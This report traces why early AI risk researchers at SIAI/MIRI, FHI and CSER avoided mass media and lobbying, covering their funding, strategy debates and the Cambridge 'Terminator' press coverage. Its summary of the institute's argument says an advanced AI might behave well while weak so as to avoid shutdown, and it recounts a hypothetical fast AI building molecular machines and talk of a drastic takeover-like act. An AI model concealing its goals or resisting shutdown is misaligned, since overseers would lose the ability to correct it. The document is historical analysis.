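# Why early AI risk researchers stayed away from the press and politics

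## Who the early strategists were and what they kept quiet about

From about 2000 to the mid-2010s, only a handful of people worked full time on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them did research, tried to win over useful people one at a time, and recruited selectively. They chose not to campaign in the mass media or lobby governments. This report calls that approach "quiet work".

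The early strategists worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual tasks people can. Nobody then knew how to build AGI or when it might arrive, but the strategists considered it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future.

### The people and their organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, had no formal education after high school. He came to the subject through the extropians mailing list, an internet forum for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. Around 2000 he wrote a strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity*, and in July 2000 he formed the Singularity Institute with the help of two supporters, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. Its full name was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence,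 abbreviated "SIAI" in older documents, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For years it did little more than support Yudkowsky's own research.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, had joined the same mailing list in 1995. In 2005 he became the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, which began as a three-year project with money from James Martin, the benefactor of a new interdisciplinary school there. The ethics of human enhancement took up much of FHI's early work, as his former colleague Anders Sandberg recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). AI became a major focus only after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and found the AI chapter "getting out of hand". That chapter grew into *Superintelligence*, published in 2014.

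Carl Shulman and Luke Muehlhauser, two younger figures who matter for the discussion of strategy, took up new posts at the Singularity Institute in 2011. Shulman was hired as a researcher, having already volunteered there and written on arms control and AI. Muehlhauser became executive director. He said in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011) that he had gone from intern to head of the organisation within nine months of first contacting it.

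The third body, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), came late. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, announced it in November 2012, to a good deal of press coverage. They had no premises or long-term funding yet. Nine months later, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* (2013), the centre had a host within the university, a seed donation from Tallinn, and an acting manager who was still working for FHI.

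These groups overlapped a great deal. Bostrom advised the Singularity Institute, Tallinn donated to it, and CSER wrote its first large grant application with FHI.

The organizations were also very small. In *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (2011), Sotala compared the two older institutes to decide which deserved his donations. The Singularity Institute had revenue of $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009, and paid salaries to three people each year. A reader of Sotala's post estimated that FHI had about $711,000 for the year from October 2008, by doubling the donations listed in its annual report, which put donations at about half of the budget. Sandberg remembers three salaried researchers at FHI besides the director, and for half of 2008–2010 there were only Bostrom and Sandberg himself.

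More detail on the Singularity Institute survives because outsiders asked for it. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. His notes (Karnofsky, 2011) give expenses of around $500,000 a year and four full-time salaries, from $36,000 for the researcher Anna Salamon to $80,000 for Yudkowsky. Income over the previous year had been $500,000 to $700,000. The investor Peter Thiel supplied $250,000 of that, between a third and a half. A prospective donor went through the institute's tax filings and reported in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) that thieves had taken $118,803 in 2009, nearly a fifth of that year's revenue, and that the institute's reserves would not have covered a year of operations.

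### The risk they saw

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) sets out the Singularity Institute's argument, starting from an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. A machine intelligent enough to improve its own design would become better at finding further improvements, and would soon far surpass human intelligence. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and later writers called it the Singularity. Its speed depends on how much each improvement helps with the next and how quickly the easy improvements run out. Yudkowsky and his co-authors expected it to be fast. They thought software was the obstacle to powerful AI, and that by the time somebody wrote the right program there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. They also saw no reason for progress to stall near the human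 level, since humans may be the least intelligent species capable of building a civilisation. The first AI able to do AI research as well as people, for which they gave no date, might therefore become superintelligent before researchers and policymakers had worked out adequate safety measures.

The danger in this picture comes from indifference, not malice. People need energy and materials to live, and a superintelligent machine might use them for something else. It might also behave well while it was weak, to avoid being shut down before it achieved its goals, so early good behaviour would prove little. The institute proposed Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way while the machine rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought such stability was possible in principle. They argued that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want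 to kill, and that an AI that wanted good outcomes would likewise refuse to remove that wish. Specifying the goals is the hard part, because human values are complicated and people cannot identify them by introspection, so an AI might have to learn them from people instead of following a fixed list. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, restated the argument as an outsider. On his reading, the institute held that AGI might come within 20 to 100 years, that it would be too powerful for anyone to stop, and that without great care its goals would be "Unfriendly", since the things humans value are a tiny part of what a machine could pursue. He did not accept the remedy, and put the chance of a disastrous result above 90 per cent even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked a Friendly design.

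### What "quiet" covered

None of these people hid their views. By the end of 2010, Less Wrong, the group blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, had received more than a million unique visitors. The Sequences, his essays there and on an earlier blog, ran to about a million words, mostly on how to reason well. Muehlhauser credited Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction with a fifth to a quarter of the money the institute raised in its summer 2011 appeal.

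The institute had also held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, since 2006, which it founded with Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. *TIME*, the *Guardian* and *Popular Science* covered it, and hundreds of thousands of people watched the recordings. But the Summit dealt with many emerging technologies, so someone who read about it in a magazine might have seen only a brief mention of AI risk.

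FHI was even more visible in the press. Sotala counted about 100 media appearances from January 2009, and 95 invited lectures and conference talks from 2008 to 2010. In the same period, Bostrom and Sandberg gave policy advice to 23 groups or events, among them the UK Home Office, a Singapore government office and an American intelligence research agency. These totals cover all of FHI's work, including human enhancement, so they overstate how often its staff spoke publicly about AI.

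The early strategists mostly did not try to persuade the general public that AI might kill everyone, press legislators for particular laws, or build a popular movement. In 2011, the Singularity Institute's staff gave Karnofsky a list of their activities. Yudkowsky was turning his essays into books and planned to attend an AGI conference to make contacts. Salamon and Shulman were trying to place the group's ideas in academic publications. Others were preparing conference papers, and one man ran a programme for visiting fellows. The staff named "evangelism" as an aim, but they meant getting more people interested in order to assemble a team that could one day build Friendly AI. They mentioned no press campaign or work on legislation.

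Lack of money might explain some of this, since an organisation with four full-time salaries cannot easily add a press officer and a lobbyist. But when a Less Wrong reader asked what the institute would do with 10 or 100 million dollars, Muehlhauser answered that he would probably use it to argue the case in person to each of the world's top mathematicians, AI researchers, physicists and formal philosophers, and then pay those who agreed to come and work on the problem. Even with a budget about two hundred times larger, he intended to address only a few hundred specialists, or perhaps a few thousand, which is fairly good evidence that he, at least, preferred that audience.

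At Oxford, the line between speaking out and keeping quiet was harder to draw. Sandberg writes that FHI's ethos favoured reaching out to the public, policymakers and entrepreneurs, and that its parent school encouraged policy work. Advising a ministry about a range of future risks is not keeping quiet, though it is different from lobbying the ministry to restrict AI research. He also says that he and his colleagues often worried about too much media exposure, which took up their time and could set off "cascades of misunderstanding".

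Keeping technical results secret was separate from avoiding the press, since a researcher who withheld a theorem to avoid speeding up AGI could still be happy to explain the general danger to a journalist. Between 2005 and 2007 Yudkowsky and three collaborators worked on the mathematics of AGI and published almost none of it, in part because they did not want AGI research to advance faster before safety research had caught up. In 2011 the institute's staff gave Karnofsky a similar reason for their doubts about seeking patents or commercial products.

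These people repeatedly raised five fears when they wrote about publicity. Journalists would present the subject as a story about killer robots, and readers would laugh at it. Researchers who made alarming claims in public would get a reputation as cranks and lose the support they needed from academics and donors. Mass publicity would attract enthusiasts unsuited to careful work, who might change the character of a small group. Frightened politicians would regulate before anyone knew which rules would help. And talk of how powerful AGI might be would tempt more people, companies or governments to build it.

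### What the evidence consists of

There is no official statement of this policy. The Singularity Institute wrote its first strategic plan in 2011, eleven years after its founding. Muehlhauser said late that year that most of the strategic thinking done there and at FHI remained unpublished, and that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written" because there weren't enough people to write them. He preferred blog posts and working papers to journals, which could take from four months to two years to print an article and required dozens of hours of polishing. Karnofsky, an outsider, complained in 2012 that the institute's arguments were too vague to rebut properly, and that neither its public writings nor its private replies made clear which answers to his objections it would defend.

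Most of the record from the time is therefore informal: mailing-list messages, blog posts, and comments on blog posts. It is useful because it captures people arguing with one another at the time, often candidly. But a quick comment is weak evidence of what an organisation had decided, and some of the record is second-hand. For instance, under the transcript of Muehlhauser's video, one reader reports Shulman as having written that Yudkowsky was reluctant to release work relevant to building AGI. That may well be accurate, and it fits what the institute's staff told Karnofsky, but the reader is relaying Shulman's account of Yudkowsky's views.

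Other evidence comes from recollections, many of them written after 2022, when AI had become a subject of everyday politics and the writers knew how things had turned out. Sandberg's history is among the more careful, and he warns that it is biased and incomplete. But he does not date the worry about media exposure, and one of the tabloid headlines he uses as an example mentions Covid-19. His account alone is not enough to show that FHI's staff felt the same way in 2008.

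The documents do not show a single policy that everybody shared. CSER's acting manager promised "regular high-quality media engagement" in 2013. Muehlhauser argued in March 2011 that the Singularity Institute should publish in mainstream journals, but had changed his mind by April. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that they were still discussing how much technical work to make public. Different fears could also lead to different decisions about the press. Somebody who worried mainly about ridicule could welcome a long interview with a serious newspaper, while a colleague who worried about drawing people into AGI research had reason to decline it, especially if the journalist was likely to make the subject sound important.

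## Why a small team seemed not to need the public

The five fears are all about the harm publicity might do. People accept such risks when they expect to gain something, but Yudkowsky came to expect very little from a campaign. He believed that a small group of capable people might decide how AGI turned out, in which case a press campaign could damage the group's work while adding almost nothing to its chances of success.

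### A quiet path to the Singularity

In *The Plan to Singularity*, written before his institute existed, Yudkowsky (1999) described a quiet route to the creation of an intelligence greater than human, which he called "the Singularity". He wanted to bring it about as fast as possible, an aim very different from his later ones. He planned to use a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself repeatedly until it was far more intelligent. He feared nanotechnology, above all weapons made of molecular machines, which he thought could wipe out humanity. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by about 2010 and expected AI, at the then-current rate of progress, to take until about 2020. He therefore set 2010 as the target for a seed AI, though he would have preferred 2005.

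He was not yet very worried that the AI itself might be hostile. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes a passage in which the early Singularity Institute told readers that superhuman minds would be friendly to humanity if they followed the institute's design. The institute also guessed there that its AI would overtake people around 2008 or 2010.

In this kind of race, the public could do little but cause delay. Yudkowsky listed the conditions for the easiest and safest path: rich supporters in Silicon Valley, volunteer programmers who believed in seed AI, companies willing to use AI products, and supercomputer suppliers who would either share that belief or "turn a blind eye". He also wanted "no interference from politicians, no fad television programs about the Singularity", and for opponents of technology to be worrying about something else.

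He planned to approach audiences in the order he would need them. First came founders, funders, writers and brilliant programmers, whom he hoped to find among readers of the technology site Slashdot and of science-fiction magazines such as *Analog*. Once an institute made the idea look respectable, he would try to win over Silicon Valley as a whole through magazines like *Wired*. He would prepare the general public for the Singularity last, and only when he had to or was sure he had the resources to fight a public controversy. If the team could finish the project without it becoming a public policy issue, he wrote, "I think maybe we should."

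The budget followed the same order. With around $10 million, the institute could pay a few people to write articles and could hold conventions. Mass persuasion would come only at $100 million to $1 billion, along with a sister organisation to do the political lobbying that a tax-exempt charity could not. Yudkowsky thought that with that much money the institute would "definitely" be able to reach the Singularity. The institute would thus buy large-scale publicity only once it had enough money to succeed without it.

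Expected opposition also affected Yudkowsky's engineering plans. He had once meant to run the final program across many people's computers over the internet. He dropped the idea largely because the public or the government might object, and he thought rented supercomputers would expose the project less. He also thought the engineers who best understood the AI should decide how to design its goals, and he opposed giving that decision to a board, a government or even "a planetary plebiscite". He expected that once people treated this as a political question, every television commentator would feel entitled to second-guess the answer.

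Yet he doubted that the quiet path would last: "Is the safe path possible? Probably not." It would work only if nobody outside a minority of technology enthusiasts heard about the Singularity, or at least if nobody else believed it or passed it on, which he called "a pretty fragile situation". He thought the idea was so powerful that "if we don't spread it, someone else will." Addressing only enthusiasts might still be the best use of resources for a while, but everyone would find out eventually, and supporters should try to circulate favourable ideas before hostile ones appeared. He did not propose to deceive anyone in the meantime. An article for newcomers could leave out the most startling parts, as long as readers who later learned the full story would not feel lied to. He also made contingency plans in case AI research was banned.

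In the first version of the plan, Yudkowsky proposed to publish the core software and let volunteers and a new AI industry do most of the work, because he thought a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget. Once the Singularity Institute existed, he added a note withdrawing much of this. He wrote that an industry might be unnecessary, that the institute no longer planned to develop in the open, and that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He attributed the change to a better understanding of the technical problem, and kept the older strategy as a fallback. A private team can manage with a few donors, while an industry has to attract customers and investors and therefore needs a good reputation among people who know little about AI.

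### Local and majoritarian strategies

By the end of August 2006, when Yudkowsky (2006) finished a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes, he saw AI itself as a threat to human survival. Oxford University Press published the book, which Bostrom co-edited. In the chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) stated the case for a small team most clearly. He sorted plans for reducing a risk by how many people had to cooperate.

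A unanimous strategy needs everyone to cooperate, so one person or a small group can defeat it, and he considered such strategies unworkable. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a country's voters, its legislators, or the world's AI researchers, and can work even if some of them refuse. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to do a particular task.

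He thought majoritarian strategies sometimes work if people have decades to build a movement, make it a recognised force in public policy, and then defeat its opponents. He warned against taking encouragement from history, since historians write about the movements that changed something and ignore the far larger number that achieved nothing. He said people should not start such a campaign unless they were willing to give their whole lives to it, and that one life would not be enough. He thought raising a hundred million dollars for a local strategy would be hard but "vastly easier" than achieving global political change, though he did not consider such change impossible.

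He applied the same scheme to technologies. Speeding up a desirable one is a local strategy, because one laboratory can do it. Slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy, and stopping it altogether usually requires unanimity. Anyone who accepted this had a reason to avoid political campaigning, even if journalists were fair and politicians sensible, because halting AI would be impossible and slowing it would be much harder than doing the research.

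He argued that a majoritarian strategy could work for AI only if the first AI was unable to do catastrophic damage by itself and a majority of Friendly AIs could protect humanity from a minority of unfriendly ones. Nobody could choose whether these conditions held. If they did, AI would resemble the ordinary dangers of a society in which most people cooperate and the rest can do only limited harm. Researchers would copy one another's successes, and legislators could require them to report their safety methods publicly or penalise those whose AIs caused damage. Some researchers would still make mistakes, but it might be enough that most AIs were Friendly.

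Yudkowsky thought a different situation, which he called a first-mover effect, was more likely. The first AI to pass some threshold, such as the start of an intelligence explosion, would determine the future. It could destroy humanity if it was unfriendly, or prevent any hostile successor from doing so if it was Friendly. He compared this to humans, who differ only slightly from chimpanzees in evolutionary terms but got slightly ahead and ended up with all the technology. A single team would then need to build a Friendly AI only once, but it would have to succeed on the first try and before anybody less careful finished.

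Speed was an important part of the reasoning. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that thought a million times faster than a person, worked out how proteins fold, ordered some from commercial laboratories, and used them to begin building molecular machines. He supposed the ordering and delivery might take a week, which would give the AI almost 20,000 years' worth of thinking time. He admitted he had made the scenario up. But if anything like it was possible, no parliament would have time to respond, and the outcome would depend on what the builders had done beforehand.

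He called sharp jumps in intelligence likely but declined to give exact odds. He argued that people should prepare for them even without being sure they would happen. A plan designed for slow progress would fail catastrophically if AI improved suddenly, but people who had planned for a sudden jump would be no worse off if progress was slow, because they could switch to making the majority of AIs Friendly.

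That argument works well for technical research, since a method that keeps a fast-improving AI safe will probably help with a slow one. It is much weaker for politics. He says a movement takes decades to build, so people who discovered late that they needed one could not quickly switch to politics. Somebody would have had to begin the unpromising political work early as insurance, which the chapter does not provide for.

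### How much politics had to offer

Simple arithmetic makes the dependence on the small team easier to see. The example below is this report's own, and its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose that a quiet team has a probability p of making AGI go well. Publicity lowers that probability by c, because it brings ridicule, unsuitable recruits and so on. It also creates an independent chance b that politics will make AGI go well instead. With publicity, things go badly only if the team and politics both fail, which has probability (1 − p + c)(1 − b). Without publicity, they go badly with probability 1 − p. Publicity therefore pays only if

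b > c / (1 − p + c).

| Quiet team's chance of success (p) | Loss caused by publicity (c) | Chance that politics must exceed (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.028 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.021 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 |

Someone who gives the team a 30 per cent chance of success, and thinks publicity would reduce it to 20 per cent, should stay quiet unless political action has more than a 12.5 per cent chance of working. In 2005 that might have seemed unlikely for a few unknown people with no lobbyist. If the team's chance is 5 per cent and publicity would reduce it to 3 per cent, a political chance of slightly over 2 per cent is enough to justify going public.

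Most of that fall comes from the smaller loss, as the second row of the table shows. But publicity cannot reduce the team's chance of success by more than p, so the required political chance can never be greater than p. A person who gives the team a 5 per cent chance should favour a campaign with a 6 per cent chance of success, even if it would ruin the team. Karnofsky's estimate of a more than 90 per cent chance of disaster would put p below 0.10, so a campaign would need at most a one-in-ten chance of success to justify the publicity, however much ridicule or bad recruits harmed the institute.

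The model leaves out two considerations that favour staying quiet and one that favours going public. AGI might go well through luck, without help from the team or from politics, and publicity that hurried careless developers would reduce that chance too. The team and a political campaign may also succeed or fail together, for example if both depend on AI safety being fairly easy. A campaign would then mostly help in cases where the team would have succeeded anyway. However, a political agreement that delayed AGI might give the team time to finish.

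### How the premise fared

The expectation of a sudden jump had critics while the strategy was still in force. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a research associate at FHI, disputed it at length with Yudkowsky in an exchange collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson expected progress to come from many innovations spread across many organisations, so that no single project would outgrow the rest of the world. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) complained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he could not find the institute's argument laid out clearly anywhere. He had to reconstruct it himself, and his version included the step that an advanced AGI would "probably" improve itself very rapidly.

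So far, progress has looked more like Hanson's picture. Through 2026, rival companies have released one model after another, seldom very far apart in ability, and governments have had years to notice. A sudden jump could still come later, particularly as companies give more of their research to AI systems. But Yudkowsky neglected politics because he thought there would be no time for it, and there has already been more time than the week he imagined.

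The sums of money were also too small, at least for the methods that have worked. DeepMind, a British AGI company founded in 2010, sold itself to Google in 2014. OpenAI started as a non-profit laboratory in 2015 and created a profit-making arm in 2019, saying it would need to invest billions of dollars, much of it in computing. In 2025 it announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, four hundred times the $100 million Yudkowsky had given as an example of a large but obtainable sum. The Singularity Institute could not have competed in that market. Yudkowsky's discarded 1999 plan was more accurate in this respect, because it required the effort of a whole industry.

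Not everyone accepts that such spending is necessary. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that superintelligence "doesn't require much compute, just ideas", and that people are making progress on the ideas. If he is right, the giant data centres reflect the cost of only one method, and a small group might still find a cheaper one. But small teams have not led the field so far.

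High costs also make politics more promising than Yudkowsky's scheme suggested. He considered a halt hopeless because it needed unanimity, and getting all the world's programmers to agree probably would be hopeless. But if only a handful of companies can afford to build the most advanced systems, and they need enormous buildings full of specialised chips to do it, far fewer parties have to agree and a government can see what they are doing. One defector could still do terrible damage, but there would be fewer possible defectors for as long as costs stayed high.

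A separate objection, made at the time, concerned the team's competence. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing participant in these debates, told the institute in 2004 that it might do more good by "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI" and exploring ways to enhance human intelligence. Building a Friendly AI also seemed to require correct answers to many philosophical questions, and Dai (2013) argued in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* that the record of past attempts made it very unlikely that one team would have them all.

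At the end of 2025, Dai returned to the matter in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025). He argued that the plan to build a "world-altering Friendly AI" had been a bad one even given what people knew at the time, because a small team working quickly and secretly could not find every hidden flaw in its design. He pointed to cryptography, where researchers have found false assumptions in published security proofs even after years of expert scrutiny. He added that the plan would have given a few people enormous power, and that most of the world, if informed, would not have trusted them with it. Telling the public would have allowed people to object, a benefit that Yudkowsky's comparison of downsides leaves out.

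Byrnes replied, partly as devil's advocate, that listing the plan's faults was not enough, because its defenders had always thought it was a bad plan but that the alternatives were worse. He expected a large international project to have much the same faults, and probably to end worse than if MIRI had built the AI in 2010. He also thought Dai had treated two decisions as one, since MIRI could have tried to build AGI without talking about it, or talked about it without trying to build it. A small team with a good chance of success may not need public support, but it needs to keep quiet only if it also expects speaking to do harm.

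Participants in the same discussion disagreed about whether MIRI had meant to build AGI. Dai first described the plan as one "to take over the world", but changed the wording after others objected. Oliver Habryka, who runs the Less Wrong site, said he had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about ten years. In his experience, they wanted to make technical progress, create a large public field of research, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the important decisions. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, remembered talk inside the organisation of using a limited AGI for a drastic act, such as destroying the world's advanced chips, but said it was unclear how large a part MIRI itself expected to play.

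The evidence for the earlier years favours Dai's account. Another participant, Eli Tyre, quoted a video posted online in 2011 in which Yudkowsky said the institute existed to build a Friendly AI: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." In 2013 Muehlhauser wrote that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. Habryka mostly remembers a later period, so both accounts may be accurate.

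Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records Yudkowsky's view, in October 2013, that the AI did not necessarily have to come from "MIRI's basement". But he had never had much hope of going to an ordinary AGI project thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world, and giving it results that would make its AI safe. The builders would have to work from the very beginning with far more concern than any existing AI project showed. On this view, MIRI needed to find and train unusually careful researchers, wherever they eventually worked, and the wider public could do little to help.

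At least one of his colleagues treated the question as open. *AI Risk and Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) listed both raising awareness of safety concerns and forming a Friendly AI team among the options whose value still needed to be worked out. MIRI made public campaigning a priority eleven years later.

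## Fear of being laughed at as Terminator believers

Much of the damage that early AI risk researchers expected from publicity involved *The Terminator* (1984). In the film, an American military computer system called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity, then sends a robot assassin back in time to kill the mother of the human resistance's leader. Journalists writing about dangerous AI often mentioned the film or printed a picture of the robot's red-eyed metal skull.

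Some researchers worried that *The Terminator* would make people dismiss AI risk. A reader who saw a picture from the film beside an article might take the article for entertainment and never consider the argument. A charity's grant officer who saw the same article might not want to explain to her board why she was funding research on killer robots. A scientist might avoid the topic because his colleagues would laugh, and an official might decide that no minister could mention it in public.

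Others worried that readers would believe the warning but think the danger came from armed robots that become conscious and hate people. These readers would then ask for protections such as a ban on armed robots, and an official who listened to them might do nothing about a program with badly chosen goals running in an ordinary data centre.

These two predictions conflict, because people who laugh at a danger do not demand laws against it. One article could hardly make the same reader do both. If Terminator stories frighten people, that is evidence for the worry about misunderstanding and against the worry about ridicule.

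### The Cambridge launch

The announcement of CSER, the Cambridge centre, is the best-documented case. On 25 November 2012 the University of Cambridge published an article in which the founders proposed to study "extinction-level" risks from biotechnology, AI and other technologies. Huw Price took care to explain that AI could be dangerous without being hostile. Gorillas are dying out, he said, because humans control the environment to suit themselves, not because they hate gorillas.

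Price also expected people to find the subject silly. He acknowledged that some of the ideas seemed far-fetched, and said this was part of the reason for having a centre. If the risks were real, he said, scholars' neglect of them for sociological reasons was "an additional danger". He hoped Cambridge would give the subject "academic respectability", so he wanted to attach the 800-year-old university's name to it as publicly as possible rather than work quietly.

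The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a photograph of the Terminator and a short account of Skynet. Another headline announced that a "Terminator centre" would open at Cambridge, and a third reported that "Cambridge boffins" feared the "RISE of the MACHINES". The Indian newspaper Millennium Post credited the *Daily Mail* with the news in *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012), and Fox News also used the phrase "terminator studies" in the United States. TechRadar's *Super brains to guard against robot apocalypse* told readers that "this isn't a joke" and mentioned "tin-foil millinery". The environmental magazine Grist suggested that the British drink so much that they are probably hallucinating half the time.

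The mockery did happen, but it was not universal. The Independent's *Will machines kill mankind?* did not mention *Terminator* in its headline. Coghlan's *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (2012) was a sober report that mentioned nuclear war, engineered plagues and climate change alongside robots. Some writers joked and then took the project seriously. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) described the plan as "Terminator style", but also mentioned the respectable advisers and "the Cambridge name", which is roughly the effect Price wanted.

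At least one reader reacted as the theory of ridicule predicts. After reading the BBC's report, Steven Hill, a columnist for a local newspaper in British Columbia, wrote in *Robot uprising to be studied* that three of the centre's four subjects were "perfectly reasonable" and wondered whether the other, evidently the robots, was "batshit crazy". But it is hard to know whether the Terminator influenced his reaction much. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, recalled meeting a Cambridge zoologist who worried about deadly designer bacteria but considered AI risk comparatively far-fetched. The zoologist was talking in person to Price, a founder of the centre, with no picture of a robot in front of him.

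The coverage also reached people who were inclined to agree. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a collection of links posted on Less Wrong, was written by someone who had first heard of the centre within the previous hour, although Luke Muehlhauser had announced it there in April.

Several of the jokey articles did describe the correct danger, despite the worry that readers would learn about the wrong one. Near the end of its report, the BBC quoted Price's warning about "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". Grist quoted the same words among its jokes. Gizmodo called the point about indifference "particularly chilling", but also repeated Price's admission that people tended to regard the subject as "a flakey concern". Anyone who read to the end could have learned that machines need not hate us to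 be dangerous, but many people only look at the headline and the picture, which were about a robot uprising.

### How one joke could affect funders and officials

Sandberg, at FHI, tried to explain the headlines in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*. He argued that people quickly judge from the surface of a message whether it is worth considering. A claim can seem silly because it contradicts common sense, because knowing whether it is true would make no practical difference, because believing it would associate the listener with low-status people, or because it is politically unacceptable. People also dismiss serious arguments that resemble silly ones. Sandberg thought this habit filters out a good deal of nonsense but works badly for dangers nobody has experienced.

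He described the press coverage as a loop. The contrast between staid old Cambridge and the wild future threats it investigates makes a good story. Editors illustrate it with an image everybody recognises, even if the researchers have explained that the real threat is different. Other outlets copy the story and distort it further. The next journalist to write about AI has absorbed these images and starts from them.

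Sandberg wrote that education and status do not protect people from the silliness heuristic, and that important people are often more sensitive than others to looking foolish or taking an unpopular position. If he was right, a researcher who avoided newspapers and approached only funders and officials would meet the same reaction in private.

He considered several ways round it and found fault with all of them. Researchers could choose a title so bland that no journalist would call, such as "Reducing the risk of intelligence excursions", but then funders and decision-makers might not care either. They could play down everything that sounded radical, but they would soon spend their time trying to silence colleagues who mentioned it. He preferred to establish a reputation for good sense and lead people gradually from one reasonable proposition to the next. This approach does not fit into a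 sound bite, and he thought it might take a lifetime. It favours long conversations and essays over news stories, which is close to working quietly, though it does not require secrecy.

### What happened to the centre afterwards

The new centre had trouble raising money, as one would expect if ridicule spread from newspapers to funders and officials. In January 2013 it applied to the European Research Council for enough to run a five-year programme, passed the first two rounds, and failed at a late stage. An application to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council also failed. The centre's acting manager said reviewers had ranked both applications highly, and blamed the European result on the large sum requested for something that was not a traditional academic discipline.

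He had good reason to describe the result kindly, and a reviewer who thought the subject absurd might not have said so in writing. Still, high rankings would be unlikely if the subject were widely derided. Small new fields often fail to win very large grants, and nobody knows how the application would have done without the headlines.

Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers had joined the centre's advisory board by the summer of 2013, after the jokes had appeared. Two months after the launch, the *New York Times* published Price's essay about the project. The grant recorded in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* ran from October 2015 to September 2018. The centre's first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, nearly three years after the announcement, and it later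 grew to a full-time team of fourteen, according to CSER. CSER's *Fundraising Success* lists later donors, including the Isaac Newton Trust, the Blavatnik Family Foundation and the Grantham Foundation.

Officials also listened to AI risk researchers. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a submission to Britain's national assessment of university research, describes how staff of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk helped set up a parliamentary group on future generations, submitted evidence to the European Commission before its white paper on AI, and contributed to United Nations negotiations on autonomous weapons. A House of Lords committee cited a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that the centre had written with the Future of Humanity Institute.

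The university wrote the submission to claim credit for its influence, so it probably overstates that influence. A more serious limitation is that much of this work concerned criminals misusing AI, the interests of future generations, or climate change. Members of Parliament could welcome all of it while privately considering a machine takeover absurd. The record shows that an institution could be called the "Terminator centre" and still gain a hearing in government, but it is weaker evidence that the government took the risk of a machine takeover seriously.

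### Researchers' complaints and advice

AI researchers and people worried about extinction both complained about the pictures, but often for different reasons. When *Terminator: Dark Fate* opened in 2019, the BBC's *Why Terminator* collected the views of several scientists. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said the films did not fit the way researchers build AI, and that superintelligent systems were very far off. Edward Grefenstette of Facebook said of the films' uncontrollable, all-powerful AI: "that's not going to happen". These researchers feared that the public would believe the films, while researchers who worried about extinction had feared that nobody would believe their warnings.

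The scientists' comments do not clearly show that the film had discredited the subject among experts. Grefenstette gave a reason for his doubts that had nothing to do with the film, which was that recent systems were still learning very specific skills in controlled settings. Bengio later became one of the best-known scientists warning that people might lose control of AI, so the old films did not stop him from taking the subject seriously.

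The researchers mostly advised the press about illustrations. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher, said journalists should show the cubicles of the people who develop AI and stop treating it like something dug out of the ground or found on Mars. Neil Lawrence of Cambridge said he assumed that an article with a Terminator picture was clickbait. The BBC agreed that the press was responsible for getting the story right, then asked whether readers would have clicked on its own article without the picture of a killer robot.

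The main difficulty is that a Terminator picture attracts readers for the editor but exposes the researcher to ridicule. A careful interview cannot change this, because the person interviewed seldom chooses the photograph. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) complained about a related problem during the publicity of 2014–2015, when reporters wrote alarming stories without interviewing the researchers involved.

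Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then CSER's executive director, explained better how films mislead people who do take the risk seriously. He told an interviewer for the Templeton World Charity Foundation that a Hollywood film needs a protagonist and a story arc, while real events may be less exciting. People who concentrate on a Terminator scenario therefore consider only a small and perhaps unrealistic subset of what could happen. Price had made a similar point about consciousness. He imagined an automated factory that made more furniture by taking over resources people need, and said it could be dangerous without appreciating philosophy.

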